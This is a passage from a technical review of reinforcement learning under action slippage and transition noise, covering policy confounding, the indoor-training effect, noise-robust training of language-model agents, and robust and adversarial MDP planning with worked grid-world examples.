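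Here $P^\pi(s,a\mid\Phi(s))$ is the share of the pair $(s,a)$ among all state-action pairs that look the same under $\Phi$, and $\tilde Q$ is the average value of the other pairs in that group. The factor in front gets smaller as $(s,a)$ becomes more common in the group.

However, PPO normally uses advantages, and it still failed in the original experiments. Suau attributes this to the way most implementations normalise the advantages in each batch, subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. For example, a batch might come from the square next to the door, with the agent always holding the key. The agent moves right in 90% of cases, with an advantage of 0.006, and left in 10%, with an advantage of −0.044. Normalisation turns these into about 0.33 and −3. The weight on moving right grows more than fiftyfold, although the batch contains no new information about the key.

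PPO did well on the test versions of all three grids without normalisation, but failed the Key2Door test with it. Agents trained on raw action values failed on all three grids. Larger batches helped them in Key2Door and Diversion but hardly at all in the T-Maze.

The evidence for the proposed mechanism is less clear in the T-Maze. Agents trained on advantages kept using varied routes there, while those trained on raw values settled on one route per colour. Varied routes alone would stop location from revealing the signal, so the advantages may have protected the policy mainly by keeping its routes varied. Suau used the same three grids as before and draws no conclusions about more complex tasks.

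### Never visited, forgotten or confused

A wrong action in an off-route state can have three causes. The agent may never have visited the state in training. It may have visited the state early on, learned what to do and later forgotten it. Or it may treat the state like one it visits regularly that calls for a different action. A Q-learning table and a neural network behave differently in each case.

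| Cause | Table with an entry for every full state | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Never visited | The entry keeps its starting value, so the choice is arbitrary | The network extrapolates from other states, well or badly |
| Visited and forgotten | The entry keeps its last estimate, which may be rough | Updates for other states can overwrite what it learned |
| Confused with a visited state | Cannot happen, since each state has its own entry | The network can learn to ignore the variable that separates them |

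How well the table prevents confusion depends on what it stores. In the T-Maze, a table with one entry per location would have to give the same action for both signals, even if the agent had visited every location thousands of times.

*Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) shows forgetting in an especially simple setting. The environment has two separate 20 × 20 rooms. The agent should go from the top left to the bottom right in one room and the opposite way in the other. It always sees its position and the room number. A third of the way through training, the researchers moved the agent from the first room to the second. DQN's performance in the first room collapsed. A Q-learning agent that works much like a table, with separate features for each room, kept performing well there.

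Forgetting also happens when the task stays the same. Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting is Everywhere*, measure it as the change in a learner's predictions when it trains on data it generated itself. Such data contain nothing new, so any change means the learner has lost something. They found forgetting in a DQN agent that was learning only to balance a pole on a cart. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions* (2025) cites earlier evidence that a large replay buffer largely masks forgetting within a single task. This fits the results with the two buffer sizes, so DQN's good performance on the three grids may be due as much to its stored data as to how it learns.

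Training off the route can also make a policy forget the route itself. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) took a policy that had already learned the best route from the start of a maze and trained it from a misleading region off that route. The policy was slow to find its way back, and after rejoining the route it often kept wandering instead of following the part it had learned. Saving the successful returns and training on them again sped up recovery and helped the policy retain more of the original route.

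These causes can overlap. In the T-Maze, PPO first used the signal near the end of the maze and later stopped, so it forgot a distinction and so confused two states. To tell the causes apart, an experimenter can count the agent's visits to a state, test copies of the policy saved earlier in training, and change one variable at a time to see whether the action changes.

The robots' failures in the relay test are harder to classify. Suau and colleagues regard them as a simple form of policy confounding, in which the agents may have come to rely on their usual postures. But when Lan and colleagues plotted the states of six Humanoid agents on a two-dimensional map, the states barely overlapped, so an agent that takes over from another is mostly in situations it has never seen. Poor extrapolation would explain its falls just as well, and the relay test does not show whether the network ignores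 anything it needs.

### Confirmation in other environments

*Deep SPI* (2025) describes confounding in a grid with two parallel corridors. The best policy moves right everywhere except at the end of the top corridor, where it goes up. A policy that cannot tell the corridors apart goes up at the end of both. PPO alone did not learn to distinguish them, but a method that also learns a model of the environment did.

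*Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) reports a related problem with background colours. An agent starts at one end of a cross and has to reach the centre. It trained on four versions, each with its own starting point and background colour, so the colour alone predicted the correct move on the best routes. The agent, trained with PPO, solved all four versions but failed when the background was white.

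Their remedy, Explore-Go, begins each training episode with an exploration phase of random length, and the agent learns to solve the task from wherever that phase ends. It therefore sees each colour in several positions, so the colour no longer predicts the move. PPO with Explore-Go performed much better on the white background. This test goes beyond slippage, because slips could not turn the background white.

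However, more exploration is not always enough. In a larger grid with four rooms, Weltevrede and colleagues added random transitions to DQN's replay buffer. DQN then performed slightly better on new layouts, but its value estimates across the training layouts became less accurate on average. A network can learn wrong values for the extra states because the random moves often lead to actions whose consequences it has rarely seen. Explore-Go avoids much of this problem by following the agent's own policy from each new starting point to the goal.

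### Fixed ice and random slips

None of the three original tests uses random slippage. The ice moves the agent by a fixed rule, two squares down from the upper route or two squares up from the lower one. The diversion sign always forces the agent into the bottom row, and Key2Door changes only the starting square. All the resulting situations are possible in the training version, so the tests cover off-route states, but they put the agent there every time.

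The return lost in these tests is therefore a poor estimate of the loss under slippage. In the T-Maze, a policy that relies only on its location ends at the wrong goal whenever it crosses the ice, and scores 2 points less than it would at the correct goal. If the maze had no ice but had inclusive uniform slippage at 0.2, with four possible moves, the policy's first move would go the opposite way in 5% of attempts. This would lower its average return by only about 0.1 points, although later slips would add to the loss.

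Suau and colleagues designed the grids to make the effect visible, with routes that reveal exactly the variable the agent needs to remember. They leave open how common policy confounding is in realistic tasks, but they cite earlier work in which agents appeared to rely on game timers and background clouds, which change predictably as long as the agent plays as usual.

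## Training with noise compared with training without it

An experimenter who expects slips at test time can also train the agent with them. Slips move the agent off its usual route, where it can learn what to do, and each fall lowers the estimated value of the action that risked it. For instance, randomly overriding 20% of PPO's actions during training preserved its test return on two of the three grids that Suau and colleagues used. The slips in this kind of training are random, whereas worst-case training prepares an agent for the most harmful dynamics in a given set.

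But noise also makes learning harder. Take the square on the cliff grid that is directly above the cliff and seven moves from the goal, and suppose the agent already has the correct clean values for all other squares. Without slips, "right" always gives the same result, so its estimate settles at −7. With an inclusive slip probability of 0.1, the same choice gives −7 with probability 0.925, −9 after a slip up or left, and −113 after a fall. These results average −9.75, with a standard deviation of 16.5. If Q-learning uses a constant step size $\alpha$, its estimate never settles, but keeps fluctuating around the average with a standard deviation of

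$$16.5\,\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}}$$

which is about 2.6 points for $\alpha = 0.05$. Under the same assumptions, "up" is worth only 1.8 points less than "right", so the fluctuations can easily reverse the ranking of the two actions. A smaller step size gives steadier estimates but slower learning. The agent can also miss the danger entirely. If it chooses "right" 40 times on this square, there is a 36% chance that it never falls.

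The loss terms defined earlier show when each kind of training wins. Let $T$ be a policy trained without noise, $L$ a policy trained with it, and $N$ the noise-optimal policy. Then $T$ earns more than $L$ under noise if

$$J_e(N)-J_e(L) \;>\; \text{risk loss}+\text{off-route loss of } T$$

The left side is the return that $L$ loses because it has not fully learned the noisy task. For a tabular agent, this loss shrinks to zero with unlimited training, suitable step sizes and enough exploration. Training without noise can therefore give a higher return only when learning under noise is incomplete.

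### How SARSA and Q-learning end up on different routes

The cliff grid comes from Example 6.6 in Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook. The values of two squares show how falls during exploration lead SARSA, but not Q-learning, to a safer route.

Suppose the agent has just reached the square directly above the cliff, seven moves from the goal, the table again holds the clean values, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. Q-learning's target uses the best next action, worth −7. SARSA's next action is usually "right" too, but one time in 40 it is "down", which is worth −113, so SARSA's average value for the square is −9.75. One row higher, where no single move leads into the cliff, the best action is worth −8 and SARSA's average is −8.1. The square next to the cliff is therefore worth 1 point more than the higher square under Q-learning, but 1.65 points less under SARSA.

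The difference adds up over the ten squares above the cliff. With $\varepsilon$ fixed at 0.1, a policy that walks along the edge averages about −46 per episode. A policy that walks one row higher, and moves up whenever it lands on the edge, averages about −21. Without random moves, the edge policy scores −13 and the higher one scores −15.

Q-learning ignores only the random moves that the agent makes itself. If the environment causes the slips, the agent can choose "right" and still fall, and the −113 then lowers the estimated value of "right". Given enough training on a grid with slips, Q-learning also learns to avoid the edge.

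### The indoor-training effect

The cliff grid results favour training with noise, but Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Indoor-Training Effect* that agents trained without added noise often beat agents trained in the noisy environment where both were tested. They named the effect after a tennis player who prepares for windy outdoor matches by practising indoors.

The experiments used custom, simplified versions of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout that run on small grids. In Pac-Man, a state records where Pac-Man and the ghosts are and what food is left. Pac-Man always moves as commanded, but the ghosts move at random even in the version without added noise, so training "indoors" was never fully deterministic.

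To add noise, Bono and colleagues listed every reachable state and computed the probability $p_{ij}$ of moving from state $i$ to state $j$ under each action. They then changed these probabilities to

$$\frac{|S|\,p_{ij}+\delta_{ij}}{|S|+\sum_j \delta_{ij}}$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states and each $\delta_{ij}$ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0. The standard deviation is 0.1 in the low-noise setting and 0.5 in the high-noise setting. The program draws new values before each game. Dividing by the total makes the probabilities sum to 1, and the factor $|S|$ stops the noise from swamping the legal moves when there are many states.

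The printed formula can produce negative probabilities because about half of the draws are negative. If the program sets these to zero, the noise moves about 4% of the probability to random states in the low-noise setting and about 17% in the high-noise setting.

The experiment covered 60 variants: 33 of Pac-Man, 18 of Pong and 9 of Breakout. They differ in layout, noise and the behaviour of the ghosts or the opposing paddle. Of the 60, 36 contain injected noise, 18 are the same games without it, and six have ghosts that can teleport.

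The agents used tabular Q-learning or SARSA. They explored either $\varepsilon$-greedily or with the Boltzmann rule, which is more likely to pick actions with higher estimated values. Each agent trained for 1,000 episodes and played ten test episodes after every ten training episodes. Bono and colleagues averaged the results of 500 agents per condition.

In the largest reported set of comparisons, on the Pac-Man layout called v4, agents trained without noise scored higher than agents trained with it at both noise levels, with both algorithms and both exploration rules. They also scored higher on other Pac-Man layouts where the ghosts tended to follow Pac-Man. In Pong and Breakout, they did at least as well as the agents trained with noise. The differences were statistically significant ($p < 0.001$), but averaging over 500 agents can make even a small difference significant, so the $p$-value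 is a poor measure of how much better the agents played.

The effect also appeared in games with more natural changes. Agents that trained against randomly moving ghosts did better against teleporting ghosts than agents that had trained against teleporting ones. The paper reports a smaller advantage in Pong but describes that test inconsistently. In the text, the agents train against a randomly moving paddle and are tested against one that follows the ball, while the figure caption reverses the two paddles.

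Training without noise did not always give better results. On one Pac-Man layout with randomly moving ghosts, the agents trained without noise did worse. Bono and colleagues write that training without noise was better in "several cases", so it is unclear how many of the 60 variants showed the effect.

### Why overlapping exploration might matter

To explain the results, Bono and colleagues compared which state-action pairs the two kinds of agents had tried. They divided the pairs into those tried by both kinds, those tried only by the noise-trained agents, and those tried only by the agents trained without noise. The divergence is the combined share of the last two groups.

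On a Pac-Man layout where agents trained without noise outperformed those trained with it, both kinds of agents had tried almost all the same state-action pairs. On the layout where they did worse, there were many pairs that only one kind had tried. Across the Pac-Man variants, and also in Pong, the two kinds differed significantly more, on average, in which pairs they tried when the noise-trained agents did better.

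A plausible explanation is that an agent learns less from noise when it would have tried the same actions in the same states anyway. The noise then mainly makes its estimates less accurate. If noise leads the agent to states it would otherwise miss, the extra experience can outweigh the loss in accuracy. MIT News' *New training approach could help AI agents perform better in uncertain conditions* quotes lead author Serena Bono's comparison with a player who practises only forehands indoors and then needs a backhand outside.

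This explanation has not been tested. The researchers measured exploration after training but did not control it, so a third factor, such as the layout of the maze, could have affected both exploration and return. An experiment could separate the effect of exploration from that of other factors by starting agents in the states they usually miss while keeping the dynamics free of noise.

#### A correlation with the wrong sign

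The paper also reports a correlation that seems to contradict this pattern. It defines the reward gap as the return of the agents trained without noise minus that of the agents trained with noise. The rank correlation between this gap and the divergence is +0.43 for Pac-Man and +0.26 for Pong. A positive correlation means that training without noise does better, relative to training with noise, when the agents explore different pairs. The text and the comparison of average divergences imply the opposite, which would require a negative correlation.

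The calculation most likely subtracted the two returns in the opposite order. It may instead have used the absolute size of the gap, in which case the correlation would only mean that the two kinds of agents differ more in return when they explore differently. Which explanation is right can't be determined from the published numbers, so the comparison of average divergences is better evidence. Even with the sign corrected, the relationship is modest. A rank correlation of 0.43 accounts for about 18% of the variation in ranks, and 0.26 for about 7%.

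### How far the effect reaches

The injected noise differs from action slippage because it can change the whole state of the game, while a slip moves Pac-Man to a square he could have chosen. The noise could move Pac-Man and the ghosts at once, or bring back food he has already eaten. According to MIT News, more noise made the ghosts more likely to teleport to random squares.

It also creates different risks. Because the program draws new noise before each game, a jump is about equally likely to land in any state, whichever action the agent chooses. If $\eta$ is the probability of a jump and $k$ is the average return that follows one, the value of an action is approximately

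$$q(s,a)\approx(1-\eta)\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl[r+\gamma v(s')\bigr]+\eta k$$

The term $\eta k$ is the same for every action, so jumps don't make one action more dangerous than another. They only make plans less likely to work out, much like a lower discount factor. On the cliff grid, however, a slip is far worse on the edge than one row higher, and an agent has to learn this to choose the best route. A policy trained without noise probably has a much smaller risk loss under random jumps than under slips beside a cliff. The indoor-training effect should therefore be weaker, or absent, where slips make the usual route dangerous.

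The short training may explain part of the gap. Bono and colleagues say that the agents had converged by the end of training, at 1,000 episodes. But a learning curve can flatten before the estimates reach the right values, especially with a constant step size, which was 0.05 here. With enough training and suitable step sizes, a table-based agent trained under the test noise should do at least as well as any other agent that uses the same information. Training both kinds of agents for longer, such as 100,000 episodes, with a shrinking step size would show how much of the gap remains.

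Most of the evidence comes from tabular agents, which learn values for each state separately. In the appendix to an earlier version of their paper, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) report results for DQN that are consistent with this evidence, using 50 agents and 10,000 episodes on three Pac-Man layouts. They still list deep reinforcement learning as an open question. A neural network shares what it learns between states, so noise could harm it by corrupting many estimates at once or help it by varying its training data.

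The appendix also gives different rewards for Pac-Man. In the main text, he gains 20 points for each piece of food and loses 200 when a ghost catches him, while the appendix gives 10 and 500. A harsher penalty for being caught makes caution more valuable, so anyone reproducing the results would need to find out which rewards the agents received.

### Training with noise and testing without it

*The Indoor-Training Effect* tests agents trained with noise and agents trained without it under noisy conditions. In *MDP Playground*, Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues (2019) instead trained agents at various levels of noise and tested them without it to see what they had learned.

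The basic environment has eight states and eight actions. With a probability set by the noise level, the agent moves to a random state other than the one its action should have led to. This would not be action slippage in most environments, but here each action leads to a different state, so every wrong destination is one that another action would have produced. The noise therefore affects the agent's movements in the same way as exclusive uniform replacement.

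During training, a noise level of only 0.02 clearly lowered the agents' rewards. The same agents' rewards fell much less in the noise-free test, so part of the drop during training came from the noise disrupting play rather than from poor learning. Two of the eight states end the episode, and at this noise level an agent that always tries to avoid them still has about a 44% chance of being thrown into one within 100 steps.

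A3C, an on-policy method that collects experience from several copies of the environment at once, did better in the noise-free test after training with noise than after training without it. DQN also improved slightly. Rajan and colleagues suggest that A3C explored too little on its own and that the noise made up for this. They saw similar gains in some Atari games, where a low level of transition noise works much like $\varepsilon$-greedy exploration. In such cases, adjusting the exploration rate might bring the same benefit without changing the environment.

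Noise during training can also stop an algorithm from learning a task effectively. In Chua and colleagues' building with two slippery rooms, agents learn successor features, which predict what the agent will encounter separately from how much reward it will bring. This should help when the rewards change but the building stays the same. The agents had to reach one coloured box and avoid another, and then the boxes swapped roles. At slip probabilities of 0.3 and above, the method that Chua and colleagues designed kept working, but all the other successor-feature methods failed to learn the second task effectively. All the agents trained with slips, so the experiment cannot show whether the methods that failed would have done better if they had trained without slips and then faced the slippery rooms.

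### Small errors in every movement

Robots rarely carry out a completely different action from the one they chose, but their motors may execute actions slightly wrong. Unlike slippage, this motor noise affects every step, and researchers usually model it by adding a small random number to each part of the action.

*To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) studied how motor noise affects two ways of training simulated robots that see only camera images. One is ordinary reinforcement learning from the images. The other is distillation, in which an expert first learns with full access to the robot's state, and a second policy learns to imitate it from images. Without motor noise, distillation worked better and faster. As the noise increased, the gap narrowed, and reinforcement learning eventually did better.

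The difference comes from how much the images reveal about the robot's state. If the robot moves predictably, each new image helps the policy infer the exact state, so it can copy what the expert would do. Random movements make earlier images less informative. The imitating policy then has to copy an expert that has information it lacks, while reinforcement learning can find actions suited to the policy's uncertainty about the state.

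Song and colleagues also tested whether the expert should train at the same noise level as the final policy. They trained experts with noise of standard deviation 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5, and distilled each one in an environment with noise of standard deviation 0.2. Some experts trained with more noise than that produced better policies than the expert trained at 0.2, by a large margin on a walking humanoid and a small one on a walking dog.

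A likely reason for the advantage is that an expert trained with more noise acts more similarly in similar states, so a policy that slightly misjudges the robot's state still copies almost the right action. The advantage disappeared when the final environment had no motor noise.

As in the indoor-training effect, the best training noise differed from the test noise, but here more noise was better. The two results are compatible because Song and colleagues chose the expert for how well another policy could imitate it rather than for its own return.

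### When noise damages the learning network

Training under noise can also have a lasting effect on a neural network. In deep reinforcement learning, a network can gradually lose plasticity, the ability to fit new data. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, measure this by adding random offsets to the network's current outputs and training it to produce the changed values. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the network's initial error and $\mathcal{L}'$ the error after a fixed number of training steps, its plasticity is

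$$\frac{\mathcal{L}-\mathcal{L}'}{\mathcal{L}}$$

A network that removes 80% of the error has a plasticity of 0.8, and one that removes none has a plasticity of 0.

One study trained SAC on three simulated robots for a million steps each, adding Gaussian noise to the robot's observations in some runs and to its actions in others. Mild observation noise seriously hurt performance on the two harder tasks, a running quadruped and a walking humanoid. Action noise noticeably reduced performance only at higher levels. The two noise scales are hard to compare, though, because the robot's body absorbs some of the error in an action before the next observation.

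On the quadruped, most of the agents that learned nothing useful had lost nearly all their plasticity, and observation noise made this more common. On an easier task, a two-legged walker, the networks stayed more plastic with observation noise than without it. The trends with action noise were similar, but only at the highest level tested.

Besides the plasticity problem, the value estimates grew out of control in the worst case, the quadruped under strong observation noise, and training never recovered. Resetting the networks every 200,000 steps helped on both of the harder tasks. The advantage of resets over ordinary SAC grew as observation noise increased. Resets also helped under action noise, but their advantage did not grow with the noise level.

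These agents all trained at the noise level under study, so the results include no comparison with agents trained without noise. Bordne and Biedenkapp cite such a comparison, a 2022 study by Glossop and colleagues of a pole balanced on a cart. Agents trained with observation noise did worse than agents trained without it at every level of test noise. This finding resembles the indoor-training effect and comes from neural networks, but observation noise is a different problem from slippage.

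### Language-model agents with noisy users and tools

Language-model agents face another kind of noise, because users change their minds and tools return errors. In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained agents on simulated customer-service tasks with both problems. The simulated users could be vague, contradict themselves or add irrelevant details. The tools could fail, cut off their output, return false information or surround the answer with unnecessary text.

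Most of this is closer to observation noise than to slippage. A tool that returns false information misleads the agent about the state of the task, but does not replace the agent's chosen action with another. A failed tool call is more like a slip into a wall, since the action has no effect and the agent has to try again.

Chen and colleagues introduced the noise gradually, because too much of it can destabilise training. The agent attempts each task 64 times, at first without noise. The program then adds noise to some attempts and compares the success rates with and without it. Once the gap falls below 5 percentage points, the program makes the noise harder and adds it to more attempts, up to half of the total.

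The algorithm also normalizes rewards separately for noisy and clean attempts, subtracting each group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. If 50% of clean attempts succeed but only 10% of noisy ones do, a clean success has an advantage of 1 and a noisy success an advantage of 3. The agent therefore learns more from the rare attempts that succeed despite the noise, whereas using a single average for all attempts would make every success count equally.

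On a benchmark with noisy users and tools, agents trained this way outperformed agents trained with the same algorithm but no added noise. The average success rate across six types of tasks rose from 22.1% to 25.9% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 27.5% to 32.1% for a 32-billion-parameter model. Chen and colleagues also report better results on benchmarks without added noise. The gradual schedule may partly explain this, since the agents practised on clean tasks throughout and met harder noise only after they could handle easier noise.

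## Methods that plan for misdirected actions

An agent that trains with slips has to learn which routes are dangerous by falling. An experimenter who knows the slip rule can instead put it into the transition function and compute the best policy directly. Other methods need only a range of slip probabilities, assume an opponent picks the replacement actions, or prepare a policy without any model of the noise it will face.

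### Planning with a known slip rule

Let $v$ be the current value estimates. Executing action $b$ in state $s$ is then worth

$$x(s,b)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,b)\,\bigl[r+\gamma v(s')\bigr]$$

The agent only controls which action it chooses, so the update averages over the actions that the environment may execute:

$$v(s)\leftarrow\max_a\sum_b K(b\mid s,a)\,x(s,b)$$

Repeating this in every state until the values stop changing gives the values of the noise-optimal policy. For inclusive uniform replacement, the update becomes

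$$v(s)\leftarrow(1-e)\max_a x(s,a)+e\,\bar x(s)$$

where $\bar x(s)$ is the average of $x(s,b)$ over all actions.

Take a ledge cell three steps from the goal, with four possible moves: forward, back, into the wall and over the drop. As on the earlier ledge, the goal is worth 1, each step costs 0.02 and a fall ends the episode. The clean values are 0.96 for the cell ahead, 0.94 for this cell and 0.92 for the cell behind. Executing "forward" is therefore worth 0.94, "into the wall" 0.92, "back" 0.90 and "over the drop" −0.02, which makes the average 0.685. At $e = 0.2$, one update lowers the value of the cell from 0.94 to

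$$0.8\times0.94+0.2\times0.685=0.889$$

Under uniform replacement, the agent should always choose the move whose intended result is best. It can avoid danger only by taking a different route, not by pushing against a wall as it can on Frozen Lake.

The computed policy is optimal only for the slip rule in the model. If that rule makes slips frequent, the policy takes the longer detour even when none occur.

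### A slip probability somewhere in a range

Often the experimenter knows only that the slip probability lies between, say, 0.05 and 0.2. A robust Markov decision process replaces the single transition function with a set $\mathcal P$ of possible ones, the uncertainty set, and looks for the policy with the best worst case:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P} J_P(\pi)$$

Here $J_P(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under dynamics $P$. We can think of the minimum as an opponent, usually called nature, choosing the dynamics that give the policy its lowest expected return.

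For arbitrary sets, this problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. Most work therefore assumes that the set is rectangular. In an $(s,a)$-rectangular set, the transition probabilities for each state and action can vary independently of all the others. In an $s$-rectangular set, they can vary independently between states, but the probabilities for different actions in the same state may be linked. Either assumption lets a planner update one state at a time, as in an ordinary decision process. Dong and colleagues note that an $(s,a)$-rectangular problem always has a deterministic best policy, while the best policy for an $s$-rectangular problem may have to choose actions at random.

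If the slip probability can be anything from $l$ to $u$, and nature may set it separately for each state and action, the robust value of an action under inclusive uniform replacement is

$$q(s,a)=\min_{l\le e\le u}\bigl[(1-e)\,x(s,a)+e\,\bar x(s)\bigr]$$

The expression in brackets is linear in $e$, so its minimum is at one end of the range. On the ledge cell, "forward" is worth 0.927 at $e = 0.05$ and 0.889 at $e = 0.2$, so its worst case is $e = 0.2$. Slips would help an agent that chose "over the drop", so the worst case for that action is $e = 0.05$. The robust values are 0.889 for "forward" and 0.015 for "over the drop", so the agent goes forward.

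The same result holds beyond this example. The agent's best move is always worth at least as much as the average replacement, so the worst case for that move is always the highest slip probability in the range, $u$. For inclusive uniform slips, planning for the worst case in a range therefore gives the same result as planning for $u$.

Sideways slips are more complicated because a rectangular set can be more pessimistic than the experimenter's actual uncertainty. If an agent next to the −1 square in the Russell and Norvig grid pushes against the wall and waits for a slip, the worst case is the lowest slip probability, and if that is zero, the agent waits forever. On the next square, the worst case could be the highest slip probability. A rectangular set allows this combination, even though a single unknown slip probability would be the same on both squares.

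Dong and colleagues tested robust planning on a 5 × 5 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and earns 1 point whenever it steps onto the bottom right cell. Three wall cells lie on the diagonal between these corners. During training, the agent moved in its chosen direction with probability 0.9 and in another direction otherwise. The robust algorithm estimated the dynamics from this experience and, in each update, used the worst transition probabilities within a fixed distance $\rho$ of the estimate. An otherwise similar algorithm used the estimate itself.

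In the test, the researchers perturbed the transitions with $\rho$ = 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. The robust algorithm earned more reward at all three levels, though the paper shows the amounts only in a graph. The perturbations were fairly mild. Since $\rho$ is the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities, the intended move's probability could fall by at most half of $\rho$, from 0.9 to 0.85, 0.80 or 0.75. The grid also has no cliff or penalty, so it mostly tests how well a policy avoids delays.

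### An adversary that picks the replacement

Nature can also control which action replaces the chosen one. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, define a process in which an adversary takes over with probability $\alpha$ at each step. If the agent follows $\pi$ and the adversary follows $\bar\pi$, the environment executes actions from the mixture

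$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(a\mid s)=(1-\alpha)\,\pi(a\mid s)+\alpha\,\bar\pi(a\mid s)$$

and the agent maximises its return against the most harmful $\bar\pi$. Tessler and colleagues prove that this is a special case of a robust decision process with a rectangular set, and that it always has a deterministic best policy. This isn't true of their second version, in which the adversary adds a force to every action. There, the agent may need to act unpredictably.

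Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, give the corresponding update for episodes of fixed length. In the notation above, it is

$$v(s)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\max_a x(s,a)+\alpha\min_b x(s,b)$$

This update differs from the one for random slips only in the last term, which uses the worst action instead of the average. On the ledge cell, a random replacement sends the agent off the ledge a quarter of the time, while the adversary does so every time it replaces an action. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the updated value is 0.748, compared with 0.889 for random slips. An adversary with $\alpha = 0.05$ pushes the agent off as often as random slips with $e = 0.2$.

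This can change which route a planner takes. The table compares a five-cell ledge with a nine-step corridor, where the worst the adversary can do is push the agent back. The agent always chooses "forward", and the slip probability is 0.05 in both cases with slips.

| Replacement | Ledge | Corridor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.900 | 0.820 |
| Random, inclusive | 0.836 | 0.811 |
| Adversarial | 0.683 | 0.801 |

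A planner designed for random slips takes the ledge until the slip probability reaches about 0.073, while one designed for an adversary switches to the corridor at about 0.019. Between these values, the adversarial planner is too cautious for random slips. At a slip probability of 0.05, it does worse than the other planner by 0.025 if slips are random and by 0.08 if there are none.

The number of actions also affects the difference between random and adversarial replacement. With two actions and exclusive replacement, only one replacement is possible, so the two are identical. With 18 joystick actions, one of them fatal, an inclusive random replacement is fatal one time in 18.

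Tessler and colleagues trained neural networks for simulated robots by updating the agent and the adversary in turn. They report that the resulting policies were robust and performed better even without disturbance, and they suggest that the adversary acts as regularisation. Planning against an adversary could not improve an exact planner's clean return, because the clean-optimal policy already has the highest clean return possible. A neural network trained in the ordinary way usually falls short of that optimum, so training against an adversary may bring it closer.

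### Learning against the adversary

The update above requires $x(s,b)$, which a learning agent has to estimate. Liu and colleagues keep two estimates of each action's value, one deliberately too high and one deliberately too low. In each step, their algorithm does the following:

1. It finds the action with the highest optimistic estimate, which is the agent's choice.
2. It finds the action with the lowest pessimistic estimate, which is the adversary's choice.
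3. It executes the adversary's action with probability $\rho$ and the agent's action otherwise. Here $\rho$ plays the role of $\alpha$.
4. It records the reward and the next state, and after each episode it recomputes both sets of estimates.

The algorithm deliberately carries out the adversary's actions, so the environment itself never misdirects an action. With high probability, the gap between the two estimates at the start state also limits how far the policy can be from the best robust one.

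Their main result is about the number of episodes. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, the algorithm comes within $\epsilon$ of the best worst-case return after roughly

$$\frac{SAH^3}{\epsilon^2}$$

episodes, apart from logarithmic factors and for small enough $\epsilon$. No algorithm can do fundamentally better even in an ordinary decision process without an adversary, so preparing for one hardly adds to the amount of experience needed. Treating the problem as a general two-player game would be more expensive. The game-playing algorithms that Liu and colleagues cite need more episodes by a factor of $A$ or $H^2$, which on a grid with four actions and 100 steps per episode means 4 or 10,000.

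They tested the algorithm on the standard cliff grid, with $\rho = 0.2$ during training. They then froze the policy and, with probability $p$, replaced each action with either a random action or a step down. Averaged over 100 attempts, the policy generally earned much more than one from a similar algorithm without an adversary, though the returns appear only in graphs.

At $p = 0.2$, a policy that walks along the edge has an 89% chance of falling on the way across if every replacement is a step down, compared with the 40% calculated earlier for random, inclusive replacements. One row higher, the agent falls only if it slips twice in a row, provided that it chooses "up" after the first slip. In the last column, "down" isn't the worst replacement because it takes the agent towards the goal, so this test is slightly easier than the one the agent trained for.

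### When the worst case is too pessimistic

A worst-case policy is appropriate if the disturbance targets the agent's weak points, or if the experimenter needs a guarantee for every model in the set. Random slips don't target weak points, and they don't by themselves require such a guarantee. Abate and colleagues give the example of a drone in uncertain wind, which blows regardless of how the drone flies. A policy that assumes the most harmful wind at every moment may be needlessly cautious.

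How cautious it is depends on the size of the set, and the parameter that controls this can be hard to interpret. *Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs* (Wang, Gadot and colleagues, 2024) uses a cliff grid where the agent moves as intended with probability 0.9, to each side with probability 0.04 and backwards with probability 0.02. The agent earns 100 points at the goal and loses 1 point per step and 10 per fall. The best policy for these exact probabilities still walks along the edge. The discount factor is 0.8, so each extra step cuts the value of the goal by a fifth.

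The robust policy keeps away from the edge. It allows for any probabilities $q$ that are close enough to the original probabilities $p$:

$$\sum_{s'}q(s')\ln\frac{q(s')}{p(s')}\le 0.4$$

This seemingly small limit lets the chance of falling after choosing "right" rise from 4% to about 31%. If the true chance stays near 4%, the robust policy takes its detours to avoid a risk nearly eight times the real one.

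This kind of set also has a drawback when the starting dynamics are clean. If $p(s')$ is zero, $q(s')$ must be zero too, or the sum becomes infinite. A set around a grid where every move works therefore contains only that grid, and planning with it never accounts for slips. Wang and colleagues had to add slips to the training grid before their method could have any effect.

Their method approximates the worst case by drawing several possible next states from a simulator and picking one with probability proportional to $e^{-v(s')/\kappa}$, so the agent more often ends up in states with low value. On the cliff grid, they used five draws and $\kappa = 0.4$, which makes a state worth 0.4 less than another about 2.7 times as likely to be picked. Any ordinary learning algorithm can train on the resulting transitions. With Q-learning, the method found nearly the same policy as exact robust planning.

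Wang and colleagues also applied the method to simulated walking robots, which trained with random errors in their movements and were tested with errors biased in one direction. On the running task, the robust agents did better than ordinary ones when the errors were biased, but earned less reward under the training conditions. A smaller $\kappa$ makes the agent more cautious, and Wang and colleagues found that too small a value can make policies overly conservative.

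#### Choosing among equally robust policies

Sometimes several policies have the same worst case. Abate and colleagues choose among them with the rule described earlier, and call a policy best-effort if the rule doesn't discard it. They prove that if the set is $s$-rectangular, at least one policy is both best-effort and optimal in the worst case.

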